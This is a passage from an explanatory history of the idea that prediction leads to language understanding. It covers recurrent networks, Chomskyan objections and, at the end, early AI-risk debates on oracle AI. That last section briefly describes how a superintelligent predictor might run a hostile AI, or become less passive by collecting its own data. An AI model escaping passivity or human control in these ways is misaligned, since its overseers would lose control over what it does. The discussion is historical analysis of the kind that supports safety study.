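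LSA gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, blending its river and money meanings. A transformer adjusts the word's vector based on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different representation after "river" than after "savings". It also uses word order, which LSA discards at the first step.

LSA is also trained differently from a model that predicts the next word. Landauer and Dumais described LSA as finding the vectors that best predict which passages a word occurs in, so their method already involved prediction. But a learner can predict that "dog", "man" and "bit" will appear in the same passage without knowing who bit whom, whereas it often needs to know this to predict the next word. On mechanism, LSA is *partly borne out*. Landauer and Dumais called it one simple case of a larger class of models, and doubted that it could handle grammar in its existing form.

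## Prediction in recurrent neural networks, 1990 to 2017

Latent semantic analysis ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same. A recurrent neural network processes a text one word or letter at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones, so it can use their order. From 1990 onwards, a few researchers trained neural networks to predict the next word or letter. They believed that a network couldn't do this well without discovering structure that nobody had labelled for it, such as the difference between nouns and verbs. By 2011 some of them also believed that a good enough predictor would have to understand the text.

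### Nouns and verbs from word order

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word. The network has input units for the current word, output units for the prediction, and a layer of hidden units in between, each holding a number. After every word, the network copies the hidden values into context units. The hidden units then receive both the next word and this copy, so their values depend on earlier words as well as the current one. Training compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the connections to reduce the error.

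Jeffrey Elman, of the University of California, San Diego, first gave a small network 200 sentences with no spaces between the words and had it predict each letter. The error was high at the start of a word and fell as the word went on. Shannon's human subject had similarly made most of his mistakes at the beginnings of words. A learner could therefore use jumps in its own error as a clue to where words begin.

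For the main experiment, a program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move". It followed 15 templates, such as a word for a human, then a verb of eating, then a word for a food. The templates were not given to the network. Elman encoded each word as a list of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in a different place for each word, so the code held no information about a word's meaning or part of speech. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units on the sentences, going through them six times.

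Several foods can follow "woman eat", so no predictor could always get the next word right. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word had followed the same opening in the training sentences. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.916 out of a possible 1.

He then averaged the hidden values for each word over all its occurrences, and grouped words with similar averages. The nouns and verbs formed separate clusters. The verbs split into those that required an object, those that could take one, and those that never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into people and animals. Breakable things and foods also formed groups.

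Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such groups even in an untrained network, because the hidden values partly reflect the preceding words, and nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same verbs. Elman then clustered all roughly 27,000 individual patterns and found that every occurrence of a word was grouped with other occurrences of that word. This is reassuring, but a comparison with an untrained network would have tested Plate's concern more directly.

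In another test, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without training the network further. The average for "zog" landed where "man" had been. This resembles in-context learning because the weights stayed the same, but only loosely. The network had no trained connections for "zog", so the word's position must have come largely from its context. Also, Elman rather than the network combined the evidence from thousands of sentences.

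Elman's claim that prediction can lead a network to discover categories is *borne out*. He did not claim that prediction would lead to general intelligence, and he pointed out that nothing connected his network's categories to the world. His colleague Jay McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman thought a realistic model of how people learn words would also need information from the learner's surroundings.

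Other experiments used harder sequences. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland showed in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* that Elman's design could learn to recognise perfectly which strings obeyed a small artificial grammar. Elman (1991) used sentences like "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys", several words earlier.

### Schmidhuber's world model and history compression

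In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine made of two recurrent networks. One, the world model, learns to predict what the machine will sense next, including any reward or pain, from what it has sensed and done so far. The other, the controller, chooses the actions. Suppose a robot's controller is about to turn left and the world model predicts a painful collision. Because the world model is a network, a training procedure can work backwards through it to find how to change the controller's weights to reduce the predicted pain. The controller can thus learn from predicted collisions as well as real ones.

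Schmidhuber's design is *not borne out* as an account of how the GPT models work. They have no separate controller, because the network that predicts the next token also produces the answer, and post-training adjusts that same network. The closest parallel is the reward model that developers often use in post-training, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The design has been more influential in research on games and robots, where a machine's actions change what it will sense next.

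His second idea, history compression, dealt with a weakness of recurrent networks. Training traces each error back through earlier steps to find the connections responsible. Sepp Hochreiter showed in 1991 that this error signal usually shrinks exponentially on the way back. If it halves at every step, only about a millionth is left after 20 steps. A network therefore struggles to learn that a letter depends on one 20 places earlier, although it can easily learn that one letter follows another.

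In *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, Schmidhuber proposed shortening the distance. A lower network tries to predict each input and passes upward only those it fails to predict, along with the time at which each occurred. A higher network then tries to predict this shorter sequence. Consider the string xabcyabcxabcyabc, and suppose that the lower network has learned that "abc" follows every x or y but not which of the two comes next:

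| Step | Letter | Lower network's prediction | Passed upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | None, since nothing came before | x, at step 1 |
| 2 to 4 | a, b, c | a, b, c | Nothing |
| 5 | y | x or y, equally likely | y, at step 5 |
| 6 to 8 | a, b, c | a, b, c | Nothing |
| 9 | x | x or y, equally likely | x, at step 9 |
| 10 to 12 | a, b, c | a, b, c | Nothing |
| 13 | y | x or y, equally likely | y, at step 13 |
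| 14 to 16 | a, b, c | a, b, c | Nothing |

The higher network receives only x, y, x, y. It can easily learn that the two letters alternate, because they are now next to each other instead of four steps apart. No information is lost, because a copy of the lower network could fill in the missing letters. Shannon's passage with dashes for the correctly guessed letters works the same way, except that an identical twin fills in the letters instead of a copy of the network.

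Schmidhuber also described a version with just two networks, in which the lower one learns to predict the higher one's internal state as well as its own next input. The lower network gradually takes over what the higher one has discovered, until ideally the higher one is no longer needed. In tests on artificial sequences with 20 steps between related events, most runs of the two-network version needed fewer than 5,000 training sequences to learn the task, while ordinary recurrent networks had made no progress after more than a million.

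Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, concluded that "only unexpected inputs can be relevant". This claim is too strong as a guide to building a learner. To count the letter c in the string above, for example, the higher network would have to reconstruct inputs it never received. Schmidhuber also recognised that a strict division into expected and unexpected inputs was crude. In a further version, less probable inputs, as measured by their code length, affect the higher network more strongly.

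The hierarchy of surprises is *not borne out*, because a standard GPT model processes all tokens through all its layers, even those that are easy to predict. But Schmidhuber also advised that, whatever your final goal, you should "train a network to predict its next input from the previous ones". He argued that this would make later learning from examples or rewards easier. That is close to how OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the advice is *borne out*. Schmidhuber has since claimed priority for much of modern AI, but what he published on this in the early 1990s is clear enough.

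### A neural network competes with gzip

Schmidhuber and Heil (1996), in *Sequential neural text compression*, then applied prediction to real text, combining a neural network's predictions with standard coding methods to compress newspaper articles. The network was not recurrent and received only a fixed window of preceding text. In the experiments reported in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, a conference version of the work, the window was five characters long. With an alphabet of 80 characters, a table covering every window and possible next character would have needed 262 billion entries. The network used only 430 hidden units and could also make reasonable predictions for combinations absent from its training data.

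A neural network trained on 40 articles from a Munich newspaper compressed new articles from the same paper by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for gzip. On another German newspaper, the factors were 2.20 and 2.03. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it had already been trained on German news articles while gzip had no prior training, and the compression factors didn't include the network's own size.

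It was also about a thousand times slower than the standard programs. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, Mahoney compressed about 10,000 characters a second with a faster network, in which only four or five connections were active at once.

Schmidhuber and Heil called neural networks promising for compression, and expected recurrent networks and longer input windows to do better still. Both forecasts were borne out. They did not claim that this would lead to general intelligence.

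### Toronto links prediction to understanding

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Ilya Sutskever, later of OpenAI, and his University of Toronto colleagues James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that a model can compress text fairly well by learning vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as "milk" often following "cow". Beyond a certain point, they argued, "any improvement in performance must result from a deeper understanding" of what the text means. They also cited Hutter's view that reaching the limit of compression would require something equivalent to intelligence, but called this more speculative.

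Their network predicted one character at a time. In an ordinary recurrent network, the new character simply adds to the input of the hidden units. In theirs, each character also changed how the previous hidden state led to the next one. After "fix" or "break", for example, an "i" suggests that "ng" will follow, but only because the earlier letters could be a verb. Neither the "i" nor the verb is good evidence by itself. With 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million parameters, the network trained for five days on eight graphics processors, using about 100 megabytes of text for each of three collections. The results below are in bits per character:

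| Test text | Sutskever's network | Sequence memoizer | PAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| New York Times | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Machine learning papers | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.22 |

The sequence memoizer was the best earlier method that worked only with characters. PAQ, a compressor by Mahoney that combines many predictors, also used whole words and did better than the network on all three collections.

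The samples were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Given "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", the most intriguing result from up to ten attempts. It was better at structure, and could close a bracket about 30 characters after opening it. It also treated the invented citation "ABC et al" differently depending on whether a bracket came before it. Sutskever and colleagues found that neither rival model was sensitive to that bracket, since both relied on exact matches with earlier text. They also scrambled seven words in the middle of passages from *Anna Karenina* and tested whether the models could identify the original order among all 5,040 possibilities. The network was right 34 per cent of the time, and the memoizer 27 per cent.

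Geoffrey Hinton (2011), in *Modeling text using a recurrent neural network*, told his class that understanding all the text on the web would be a good problem for such networks. He said that very good prediction requires the network to have "a model of what the source believes". His example was an unfinished sentence saying that Stephen Harper, then Canada's prime minister, had suspended parliament to avoid the danger of something. Harper's supporters and opponents would probably have finished it differently. He said that machine learning was still a long way from this level of understanding but would get there eventually, and that programming rules by hand never would.

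The direction of Hinton's forecast is *borne out*. Better prediction brought a much wider range of abilities, though people still dispute whether GPT-4 understands anything. The forecast is also one of the clearest early statements of the argument Sutskever made in 2023.

Sutskever and colleagues suggested that "brute force alone" might be enough for much better performance if networks had millions of units and billions of connections. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so this is *borne out*, though they presented it only as a possibility and seem to have meant better language modelling rather than general intelligence. They said such networks would need far more computing power but not how much text, so their grade on data scale is *never claimed*. Training on about a gigabyte of Wikipedia instead of 100 megabytes improved their score only from 1.60 to 1.55, which they took to mean that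 100 megabytes was nearly enough for a network of that size.

### From brackets to sentiment

Karpathy (2015) brought character models to a larger audience with *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post that went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*. Andrej Karpathy trained networks on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and the source code of the Linux operating system, and they produced convincing imitations of each. He had concluded that recurrent networks were not hard to train, contrary to their reputation. He used LSTMs, a 1997 design by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber whose memory cells can hold information over many steps. One cell in his networks switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them, although he had trained the network only to predict characters. Karpathy did not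 claim that such models would become generally intelligent, but he singled out attention as the most interesting recent innovation in network design. That judgement is *borne out* by the transformer, which uses attention to draw on earlier parts of a text.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, asked whether predicting characters could lead a network to represent something as abstract as a reviewer's opinion, which, unlike a quotation mark, usually has to be inferred from the text. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors. The network predicted one byte at a time, usually one character in English text, and reached 1.12 bits per byte.

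They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal values to label reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was right on 91.8 per cent of short extracts from film reviews, against a previous record of 90.2. It matched some earlier systems after only about a dozen labelled examples, presumably because the network had already learned most of what was required for the task.

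Almost all of that information was in a single unit. A cut-off on this unit's value classified the sentiment of full-length film reviews correctly 92.30 per cent of the time, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together. The best system at the time reached 94.09 per cent, but this network had been trained without sentiment labels. It probably learned to track sentiment because whether a customer is happy or angry affects which words come next. The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and his co-authors fixed it at its positive value, the output included "Best hammock ever!", and at its negative value, the output included complaints about blank packages and broken products. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews also contained praise.

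The experiment also showed the limits of training on one kind of text. On reviews of local businesses, the classifier's accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. With all the examples, it scored 95.22 per cent, slightly worse than a method based on counting short word sequences. The network also did poorly at judging whether two sentences describing pictures or videos had similar meanings. Radford and colleagues suggested that a network trained only on product reviews had learned little about a restaurant's atmosphere or a sea turtle hunting for fish. GPT-2's training on varied web pages later addressed this weakness.

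### What the GPT models kept

The idea of training a network to predict and then using what it learned for other tasks is *borne out*, as is the expectation that useful internal features would appear without anyone designing them. Recurrence is *not borne out*. A recurrent network must store all its information about earlier tokens in a fixed set of hidden values and process tokens one at a time. A transformer can directly access a token 20 or 2,000 places back, without passing its information through a long chain of updates. It can also process all the positions in a passage at once during training, which made it much more practical to train very large models on very large amounts of text.

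The sentiment unit was unusual because a single unit tracked a single concept. Researchers studying the insides of transformers usually find that one unit responds to several unrelated things and that a concept is spread over many units. This better fits Elman's 1990 description, in which hidden units represent concepts as patterns over the whole layer and the value of any one unit may mean nothing by itself.

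## Chomskyan and symbolic objections: grammar and systematic thought

Elman's network discovered nouns and verbs by predicting the next word. Many linguists and philosophers thought this kind of learning would never get much further, because sentences and thoughts have a structure that word sequences do not reveal. Their objections contain three claims that people often run together:

- Statistics cannot capture grammar.
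- Neural networks cannot combine familiar parts systematically, as people do when they use a new verb in old sentence patterns.
- Even a successful language model would not explain human language.

A machine could refute the claims about grammar and systematic combination by doing what they rule out. Even a perfect language model might not refute the claim about explanation, so that claim has to be tested differently.

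### Colourless green ideas

Chomsky (1957) argued in *Syntactic Structures* that being grammatical is not the same as being statistically likely. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same five words in reverse order. Both strings are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the original as grammatical. They also read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily. Chomsky assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English. Similarly, someone who has never heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" knows at once that only "whale" can go there.

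Chomsky also gave an argument that doesn't depend on frequency. Shannon had modelled language as a machine that moves among a fixed number of states and produces a word with each move. Chomsky pointed out that English allows sentences inside sentences. A whole sentence can go between "if" and "then", and it can contain an "either" and an "or" with further sentences between them. The machine has to keep track of which pairs are still incomplete. If ten pairs are open at once, and each could be of either kind, there are 1,024 possibilities (2^10), so a machine with 1,000 states can't distinguish them all. However many states a machine has, deep enough nesting will require more.

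Real sentences are never nested this deeply, and Chomsky accepted that a finite-state machine could in principle handle English if the depth of nesting were limited. He objected that the resulting grammar would be too complex to be useful. GPT-2 is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, because it predicts from at most 1,024 tokens and so has a finite number of possible inputs. But it calculates its predictions from 1.5 billion parameters instead of looking them up in an impossibly large table like the one Shannon imagined.

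In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky concluded that probability models give no real insight into some basic questions about syntax. He was more cautious in a footnote, where he did not rule out a link between statistics and syntax but said that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. The book spends so much time on simple models partly because it began as notes for undergraduates who had not met them before, as the linguist David Lightfoot points out in his introduction to the second edition.

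### Pereira's sixteen classes of words

The argument about colourless ideas assumes that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has never seen. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that only a model that copies the frequencies in its training text must do this. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had devised a way to reserve some probability for unseen events, and Good published it in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

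Fernando Pereira, then at AT&T, tried Chomsky's example on a model barely more complex than a count of word pairs. The model links each word to the next through 16 hidden classes, which it learns from newspaper text:

p(next word | current word) = Σ p(class | current word) × p(next word | class), summed over the 16 classes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" leads to a class of mostly nouns 80 per cent of the time, and that "ideas" accounts for a thousandth of that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0008 after "green", even if the pair never occurred in training. In the reversed string, "green" follows "ideas". If "ideas" leads to a class of adjectives only 1 per cent of the time, and "green" accounts for two thousandths of that class, the probability is about 0.00002, or 40 times lower.

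Such differences multiply over the sentence, so Pereira's trained model made the original about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed version. The classes also leave much less to learn. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the class model needs 320,000.

Pereira's calculation refutes Chomsky's example but doesn't answer the argument behind it. His model predicts each word from only the one before it, and no such model can solve the problem described in Chomsky's footnote. In "the man who ... are here", any number of words can separate "man" from "are". The words at each end look normal by themselves, so a reader can spot the mistake only by connecting "man" with "are".

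### Verbs that agree with distant subjects

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe the modern version of this problem in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relies on neighbouring words should wrongly favour "is".

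Comparing the probabilities of two verbs in the same place tests a model's grammar better than comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^(−49) and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^(−55), which is about 64 times lower because the words are rarer. Chomsky's point that "grammatical" doesn't mean "probable" therefore holds even for a model that has learned a good deal of grammar.

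In the agreement test, GPT-2 preferred the right verb every time the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People get about 85 per cent of such sentences right, so GPT-2 did roughly as well as people, though it could have read many similar sentences in training. Ahuja and colleagues, whose experiment Futrell and Mahowald describe, ruled this out by training networks on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb. That text was equally consistent with matching the verb to its subject and matching it to the nearest noun. When the subject and verb were separated, the networks matched the verb to the subject, as people do.

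*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), by Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, tested whether language models' probabilities could predict how natural people find a sentence. The researchers machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into four other languages and back, which gave 250 sentences of varying quality, including the originals. After corrections for sentence length and word frequency, the best model predicted people's ratings as well as a simulated human rater did. However, the most successful models used the words on both sides of a gap, and they easily beat models like GPT-2 that use only the words before it. Clumsy translations are also easier to spot than the subtle errors that interest linguists.

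Chomsky's broad conclusion about probabilistic models is *partly borne out*. He was right about the word-counting models of the 1950s, but later models captured much of the structure he had in mind. He and his colleagues had less excuse for repeating the claim once neural networks were improving. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Berwick and colleagues, including Chomsky, doubted in a 2011 paper that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than counts of word pairs. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues, again including Chomsky, claimed that statistical methods without built-in grammar could not tell questions like "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from similar ungrammatical ones. These forecasts are *not borne out* as general claims, though researchers still dispute how well models handle the most complex constructions.

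Chater and colleagues were optimistic about statistical accounts of language learning, but they too warned in 2006 that neural networks were "no panacea" and often scaled poorly.

### What a child could learn

A statistical model that can represent grammar might still be impossible to learn. In 1963 Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller supported this objection with a calculation. Suppose a verb depends on a subject 15 words earlier, and four kinds of word are possible at each step. There are then about a billion possible sequences (4^15), and a model that counts sequences has to learn a probability for each. To learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, or about three years, a child would have to learn ten every second. Miller and Chomsky wrote that nobody could seriously propose that a child does this.

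Miller and Chomsky were right about models that count word sequences, and Goodman later hit the same obstacle when he found no benefit from sequences longer than seven words. But they treated every parameter as a separate fact that needs its own evidence. A neural network can adjust all its parameters after each batch of text, and each parameter affects its predictions for many sentences. GPT-2 has more parameters than Miller and Chomsky thought a child could learn. Their argument is *partly borne out* because it was sound for the models they had in mind, but the number of parameters proved a poor guide to what a machine can learn.

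Statisticians had made a similar mistake in expecting a model with too many parameters to memorise its training data and do badly on anything new. Futrell and Mahowald describe how neural networks' errors on new data first fall, then rise, then fall again as the networks grow. Very large networks could represent absurd rules that fit the data, but training steers them towards simple ones. Many of Chomsky's followers had argued that children must be born with strict limits on the grammars they can consider, because otherwise they would settle on the wrong one. The behaviour of large networks suggests that a preference for simple rules can sometimes replace those limits.

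A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold had seemed to support strict limits. In his set-up, a learner receives an endless series of sentences from an unknown language and guesses a grammar after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar, whatever order the sentences come in. Gold showed that no learner can do this for every language in a family that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

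The proof uses a malicious teacher. Suppose one language contains only the string a, the next contains a and aa, the next contains a, aa and aaa, and so on, while an infinite language contains every string of a's. The teacher repeats a until the learner guesses the first language, then adds aa and waits for the learner to guess the second, then adds aaa, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these finite languages, it fails to learn that language. If it guesses each in turn, the teacher is presenting the infinite language, and the learner never settles on it.

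The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the sentences can come in the least helpful order, that nobody tells the learner which strings are wrong, and that only an exact grammar counts as success. Gold himself discussed ways children might escape his conclusion, such as starting with a narrower range of possible languages or getting some form of correction. If the learner hears a random sample of sentences, the absence of longer strings is also evidence against a language that contains them. For example, if half the sentences in a language are longer than one letter, the chance of hearing only "a" 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

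Pereira notes that Solomonoff and, in 1969, James Horning had shown how a learner could favour the simplest grammar consistent with the data. He adds that advocates of inborn grammar seem to have ignored this work. A language model also never has to settle on a grammar, since it only has to predict well. On whether such a model would succeed, Gold is graded *never claimed*. The later use of his theorem to argue that no general-purpose learner could pick up grammar from examples is graded *not borne out*.

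### Systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn moved the dispute from grammar to thought. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. Systematicity is easy to explain if the mind builds thoughts by applying rules to symbols, because the same symbols and rules produce both thoughts. It would be puzzling if people learned thoughts the way tourists learn sentences from a phrase book, which can include one sentence and leave out the other.

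Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network could just as easily learn one of two related sentences without the other, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why people who understand one also understand the other. They did not claim that a systematic network was impossible, but they would regard a network designed so that it had to be systematic as a symbol system running on unusual hardware. This makes their position hard to refute by experiment, because a successful network could always be such a system.

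Gary Marcus made a more testable argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but all its training examples are even, so they all end in 0. People who see these examples work out the rule and copy 1111 as 1111, but the network produces 1110. It fails because standard training changes a connection only when the input unit feeding it is active, and the input unit for the last digit was never active. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, which are placeholders that let a rule apply to any value they hold.

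Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced a test for recurrent networks. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and writes out the actions, here a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. When the commands were split at random between training and testing, the networks were almost perfect. They did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training. They also failed when the training examples showed "jump" only by itself but included other verbs in many combinations, such as "run twice". Even the best network then got only about 1 per cent of commands like "jump twice" right.

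The networks had not learned to represent the new verb as similar to the familiar ones, so they could not use it in the same way. In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the same researchers and João Loula avoided this problem by testing networks on new combinations of words they had already learned well. The results again suggested that the networks had not extracted the rules. Another kind of network, which processes neighbouring words together, did better in 2019, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that its errors were not systematic, as if it had only partly learned each rule.

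Later models largely overcame these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a relative of GPT-3, trained on both text and computer code, 14 worked examples that broke long commands into shorter ones. The model then got more than 99 per cent of the test's commands right, including those with longer action sequences. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, even though the test had been public for years and the model could have seen some of it in training. The same model got only 16 per cent right when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead.

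In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages whose words changed meaning from one language to the next. It learned to use a new verb in familiar patterns almost perfectly, but still failed on sequences longer than those in training. This suggests that a network can learn to be at least partly systematic without built-in rules for handling symbols.

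Language models can also use invented words. In 2020, Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence using the word. Critics posed a harder test, asking whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had in mind and added that the answer might change if the verb worked differently from "please". Futrell and Mahowald are rightly wary of relying on single prompts, but they also admit that they, as professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer.

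The claim that neural networks cannot generalise systematically is *not borne out*. Lake and Baroni's narrower claim, that the best networks of 2017 could not do this, is *borne out*. They also hoped that networks with this ability would be better at language modelling. Marcus's view is *partly borne out*. His diagnosis was right for the networks he discussed, but transformers learn to apply a pattern to new words without anyone programming the rules. However, transformers have attention, which his simple networks lacked. It lets them copy a word from one place to another almost regardless of what the word is, which is something like using a variable.

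The success of transformers matters less for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which was about explaining human minds. Nobody has settled whether the models have learned something equivalent to a symbol system. In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald call this an exciting possibility that researchers still need to test.

### Impossible languages and the limits of prediction

Chomsky also objected that predicting language well does not explain it. From the 1960s onwards, he held that a theory of language should explain how children arrive at the right grammar and why human languages take only some of the forms they could. In a 2012 interview with The Atlantic, he imagined replacing physics with a computer that analysed endless videos of the view outside the window. He accepted that it might predict what came next much better than any physics department, but did not think this was the purpose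 of science. His position is therefore consistent with a language model predicting well or scoring highly on language tests.

In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Chomsky and two colleagues put this view in a form researchers could test. They wrote in the New York Times that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model can learn any language equally well, including ones no child could learn, its success with English reveals little about human language.

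*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering English sentences and training small versions of GPT-2 on them. Some of the resulting languages put the words in random order. Others reversed all or part of each sentence, or removed verb endings and put a singular or plural marker four words later. Linguists often claim that no human language has rules that depend on counting words like this.

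The models learned normal English most efficiently and struggled most with random order. The reversed languages were only a little harder than their unaltered counterparts. With the counting rule, the models learned to expect the marker in the right place, but less strongly than when it came right after the verb. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well is therefore wrong for these models, but the gaps were small for some of the languages that matter most to linguists.

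*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the models learned several impossible languages easily and that the hardest was just a random shuffle. Tim Hunter objected the same year that the experiment does not compare counting rules with rules based on phrases, the kind linguists consider natural. In the version of English used for comparison, the marker is right next to the verb, so the counting rule could be harder simply because its marker is further away.

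People may not meet the standard that Chomsky set for machines. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the experiment with Kallini, point to a 2003 study in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Adults in a laboratory may learn it as a puzzle rather than as a language, so the study doesn't show that children could acquire it. But it does mean that a model of human language can't be ruled out just because it can learn an impossible rule.

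Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they succeed without an inborn grammar. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied in 2024 by testing networks on constructions that children rarely hear. For example, "the film that Ann liked and Bob hated" is grammatical, but "the film that Ann liked and Bob hated the book" is not, because the object must be missing from both halves. They found that networks trained on roughly as many words as a child hears did not adequately learn such patterns. One network improved considerably when they added more examples to its training text, so the main problem was probably too little evidence rather than an inability to represent the rule. Lan and colleagues took these results as tentative support for the view that children start with knowledge the networks lack.

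Futrell and Mahowald accept that models need far more language than children do, but doubt that inborn grammar explains the gap. Building grammatical structure into neural networks has made them somewhat more efficient, but still nowhere near as efficient as children. Better general learning methods, or information from sight and sound, might help more. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, maintain that linguistic theory still explains human languages, and how children learn them, better than the models do.

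Chomsky's claim that success at prediction would not explain human language is *partly borne out*. GPT-4 can write fluent English, but this doesn't explain how a child learns English from much less data. Language models have, however, weakened one of the main arguments for Chomsky's own explanation, the argument that grammar is too hard to learn without strict inborn limits specific to language. Defenders of those limits now need direct evidence that children have them.

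## What AI-risk writers expected of predictors

Many linguists doubted that a machine could learn even grammar by predicting text. Writers on AI risk, most of them publishing online, expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, and argued about whether a machine that only answered questions or made predictions would be safe. They seldom discussed what such a machine would learn from, but they made claims about what it could do and how long it would stay passive.

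Most AI-risk writers assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent seeking a reward or some other goal. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry from the forum LessWrong, a system that only answers questions and has no goals is "by definition not an AI at all".

### Yudkowsky, Legg and the fancy gzip

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that even a superintelligence that only answered questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", contrary to a suggestion he often heard. Almost all arrangements of a computer's memory produce nonsense, so something has to steer the machine towards the few that produce good answers. Yudkowsky thought the machine would have to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways of solving problems and improve its own code. A process that powerful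 could do great harm if it didn't share human values. He thought people overlook the need for goals because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depends on a complicated brain, a well-made watch and skills learned in infancy.

Yudkowsky's argument proved partly right. Something did have to steer GPT-3 towards good answers, and that was training. But OpenAI's engineers chose the text and wrote the code, and the model could answer a huge range of questions without ever planning what to learn or rewriting itself. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence, though, and GPT-4 is not superintelligent, so these models can't show that his fears were misplaced.

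Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He imagined a system that takes in data, updates an enormous probability distribution and then stops. People could use the distribution to look up how likely one event was given another. Legg called this "a really fancy version of GZIP", since compression amounts to prediction, and thought it could be very useful with a big enough computer and enough data about the world. But he argued that it would have no more desire for extra data or computing power than gzip does.

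Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent predictor would have to infer and run arbitrary programs to model its surroundings. If someone asked it what a hostile AI would do, it might run one. He also asked whether Legg's machine could work out Newton's laws. Legg guessed that it could not if it used only context tree weighting, a compression method that blends predictions based on different lengths of preceding data. He thought that with a better method, its predictions might reflect the laws' effects without the machine stating the laws.

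Of these writers, Legg came closest to describing GPT-3, which, like the machine he described, calculates probabilities and then stops. The direction of his claim is *borne out*, although he was thinking of data in general rather than text. The mechanism he suggested, context tree weighting, is *not borne out*, because the GPT models didn't use it. He also described how people might notice that a small change, letting the machine collect its own data, would improve its predictions, and "before you know it the machine is no longer such a passive machine".

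Another commenter expected forecasting machines to arrive before question-answering ones, and pointed out that it would be hard to put a question to a machine that only predicts what it will see next. GPT-3's users did face this difficulty, and had to write their input so that the answer they wanted was a likely continuation. The comment may be later than Legg's, since people added comments to the post over several years.

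### Karnofsky's case for tools

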